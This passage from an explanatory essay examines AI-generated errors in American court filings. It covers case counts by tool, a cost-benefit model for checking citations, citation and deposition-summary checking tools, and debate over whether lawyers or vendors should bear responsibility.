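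Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. This growth is hard to interpret because more people are using AI, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented precedents. The total could rise even if the tools were becoming more accurate and lawyers more careful.

Most entries that identify the tool list a general chatbot. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* studied 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Only 34 identified the tool, and some of those named more than one.

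| Tool | Cases |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18 |
| Westlaw's AI tools | 6 |
| Claude | 5 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 |
| Google Gemini | 3 |
| LexisNexis's AI tools | 3 |

One reason is that more people use ChatGPT. Most legal professionals use general AI tools at work, according to an industry survey that Hicks cites, and people without a lawyer are unlikely to pay for Westlaw. Another reason is that a model answering without documents tends to invent cases, which are the easiest errors to prove because a judge only has to look the case up.

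Assistants with retrieval more often misstate real cases, and a lawyer can defend such an error as a matter of interpretation. Legal Reader describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 percent were invented cases, 26 percent were misstatements of real ones and 20 percent were false quotations. Those shares partly reflect what courts can easily detect. The small number of cases involving Westlaw and LexisNexis is therefore weak evidence that lawyers using those products file fewer errors.

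Pfefferkorn also found that 90 percent of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. She suggests that overworked lawyers with little support find the tools especially tempting. That is plausible, but most American law firms are small, so the figure doesn't show that lawyers at small firms are more careless.

### When is checking worth the time?

If an assistant saves *s* minutes of drafting and each of *n* citations takes *c* minutes to check, the net saving is

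*s* − *n* × *c*.

If an assistant saves 10 minutes and each citation takes 2 minutes to check, checking 5 citations uses up the saving. The brief in *Lacey* had 27 citations, so checking them all at that speed would have taken 54 minutes. Feldman's had about 60, which would have taken about two hours.

A lawyer can confirm that a case exists and find a quotation in it in two minutes, but reading enough of the opinion to know what the court decided takes longer. At 10 minutes each, checking the 27 citations in *Lacey* would take four and a half hours. Clio claims that with linked citations, a lawyer can often review the source "in seconds per claim." At 15 seconds each, checking 40 citations would use up a saving of 10 minutes. But a lawyer who spent 15 seconds on *Washington* could confirm that it was about increases for leading roles and might still miss that the court had upheld one.

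The time an assistant saves also depends on what the lawyer would have done without it. Lawyers who research a point by hand read the main cases before they write. Checking those cases after an assistant has written the answer is the same reading done later, so it adds no work. But an assistant also lets lawyers skip the reading, so some of the time it appears to save is time they should still spend.

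The student trial suggests that larger tasks leave more time for checking. Suppose a task takes two hours without AI and the quality stays the same. A productivity gain of 50 percent would shorten it to 80 minutes, and a gain of 130 percent to about 52. That would save 40 to 68 minutes, enough to check 20 to 34 citations at 2 minutes each. Since quality rose in the trial, the real time savings were probably somewhat smaller. The students' times presumably included any checking they chose to do, which may have been less than a court would expect.

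Whether to check a particular citation depends on the stakes as well. It is worth checking if

*p* × *q* × *L* > cost of the check,

where *p* is the chance that the citation is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check will reveal it, and *L* is the loss if the error gets through. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so a two-minute check costs $10. If one citation in 100 is wrong and the check catches 80 percent of errors, then for a court brief where an error would cost $5,000, the check is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $40. For a private note where an error would cost $200, it is worth only $1.60.

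Many of the errors hurt people other than the lawyer, so lawyers who consider only their own losses will check too little. Affable lost its case, Farris's appeal was delayed, and the judges and opposing lawyers spent hours looking for cases that did not exist. Sanctions make lawyers bear some of the loss. But they deter poorly if lawyers don't expect the tool to be wrong, and Pfefferkorn found that in many of her cases the lawyer had not understood that it could be.

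### Tools that help with checking

Software can make checking easier, but different errors need different checks. The middle column of this table gives examples, and the right-hand column is based on advice from Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that offers some of the tools.

| Mistake | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.* in *Flycatcher* | Looking up the citation |
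| Misstated case | *Washington* in Howe's brief | Reading the case |
| Outdated law | The California rule on car searches that Lexis+ AI described as current | A citator, such as Westlaw's KeyCite |
| Weak argument | Giving up a point the client could have won | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Looking up a citation is free. The Free Law Project's CourtListener website can match a citation against more than 18 million in its collection, and developers can have it check a whole brief at once. Charlotin offers his own checker, PelAIkan, on the page where he publishes his database. A tool of this kind would probably have caught most of the errors in *Mata*.

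A user who looks up a citation still has to check that the case found there is the one named. Feldman's invented *Himmelstein* decision was cited as 44 F. Supp. 3d 1, meaning page 1 of volume 44 in a series of federal decisions. A real case begins on that page, but it is about dog clubs and the regulation of pet stores. Software that only checked whether the page contained a case would have approved the citation.

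None of this would have helped with Howe's description of *Washington*, because the case exists and the citation was right. It wouldn't help with weak arguments either, because a brief can argue badly without containing a false statement. Hicks cites a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings.

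Researchers have begun to build tools to help with these harder checks. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for checking summaries of depositions, which are transcripts of witnesses answering questions under oath before a trial. The paper's nine transcripts average about 3,760 lines, so a lawyer who has to check a summary against the whole transcript saves little time by using the summary.

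The software works in these steps:

1. A language model reads the transcript and extracts a list of separate facts, each with the page and line numbers that support it.
2. The model compares the list with the summary and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing.
3. It checks each of the summary's citations for accuracy and for whether the cited lines are enough to support the statement.
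4. The lawyer sees the doubtful passages highlighted and can click through to the testimony.

In one example, a summary stated that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited lines contained the amount but did not mention life insurance, so the software marked the citation as insufficient. A tired reader who saw "$10 million" in both places could easily have accepted the citation. The list of missing facts should also help lawyers notice omissions.

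Farzi and colleagues describe a prototype but did not test it on lawyers, so it is unknown whether people using it catch more errors. One of the three researchers works for Nextpoint, a litigation software company that also supported the project with a gift. The design also has an obvious weakness, because a language model makes the list of facts, and any fact it leaves out will not appear as missing. A lawyer who reads only the highlighted passages could miss an error that she would have found by reading everything.

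The paper cites an earlier experiment by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. Both results could be good signs, but they would also occur if the experts had become less careful. A better test would be to plant known errors in some summaries and count how many of them lawyers find with and without the highlighting.

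### Who is responsible for an error?

American courts hold the lawyer responsible. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a reasonable argument for changing it. Courts have interpreted this to require her to at least read the authorities she relies on. The Sixth Circuit wrote in *Farris* that lawyers must verify their citations whatever tools they use, and that Howe could not leave it to his staff to supervise the AI's work. It also suggested that lawyers consider telling clients when they use AI, protect confidential information and bill honestly for the time.

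The court added that this caution applies even to products from trusted legal companies, and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues as evidence. Some courts are writing the duty into their own rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited"; a check for existence alone would have missed Howe's errors.

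The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week. It finds that the two courts agree lawyers have a duty to verify but differ on how harshly to punish those who fail to do it.

Pfefferkorn accepts that lawyers must stand behind what they sign, but argues that vendors should share some of the responsibility and should not oversell their products or hide their shortcomings. There is a practical case for going further and asking vendors to publish their test results. A lawyer can't decide how much checking is worthwhile without some idea of *p*, the chance that a citation is wrong. The vendor can measure *p* far more easily than thousands of customers can, and it can fix a recurring error once for all of them. But it has little direct reason to do either when a court sanctions the lawyer.

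The usual reply is that only the lawyer can do the final check, because she knows the client's facts, chooses the question, and can read the case before she files. If she could blame the software, she might check even less. A published error rate could also mislead her, since it depends on the questions asked and may be out of date after the next update. Clio argues similarly that accuracy depends on the tool and the task, and that lawyers must always verify the output.

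This argument supports the lawyer's duty, but it doesn't justify keeping test results private. Even an imperfect error rate is more useful than an advertisement if it comes with a date and a description of the questions. Clio itself advises lawyers to look for independent, peer-reviewed evidence instead of vendor marketing. It can cite the student trial, in which Vincent did well, but vLex withdrew Vincent from Vals's 2025 test of legal research before publication, so lawyers couldn't see an independent score from that test.

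Making vendors pay for errors would give them a strong reason to improve their products, but they would probably pass the cost on to customers, and some lawyers already find the best databases too expensive. Feldman told the court that he had dropped his subscription after Thomson Reuters bought Casetext because he couldn't afford it. Failla was not persuaded, since the correct *Himmelstein* citation was in briefs Feldman already had. But higher prices could still push other small firms toward general chatbots with no legal corpus. Holding vendors to specific promises, such as a claim that citations are "hallucination-free," would be less likely to have this effect, because a vendor could avoid the cost by advertising only what it has tested.
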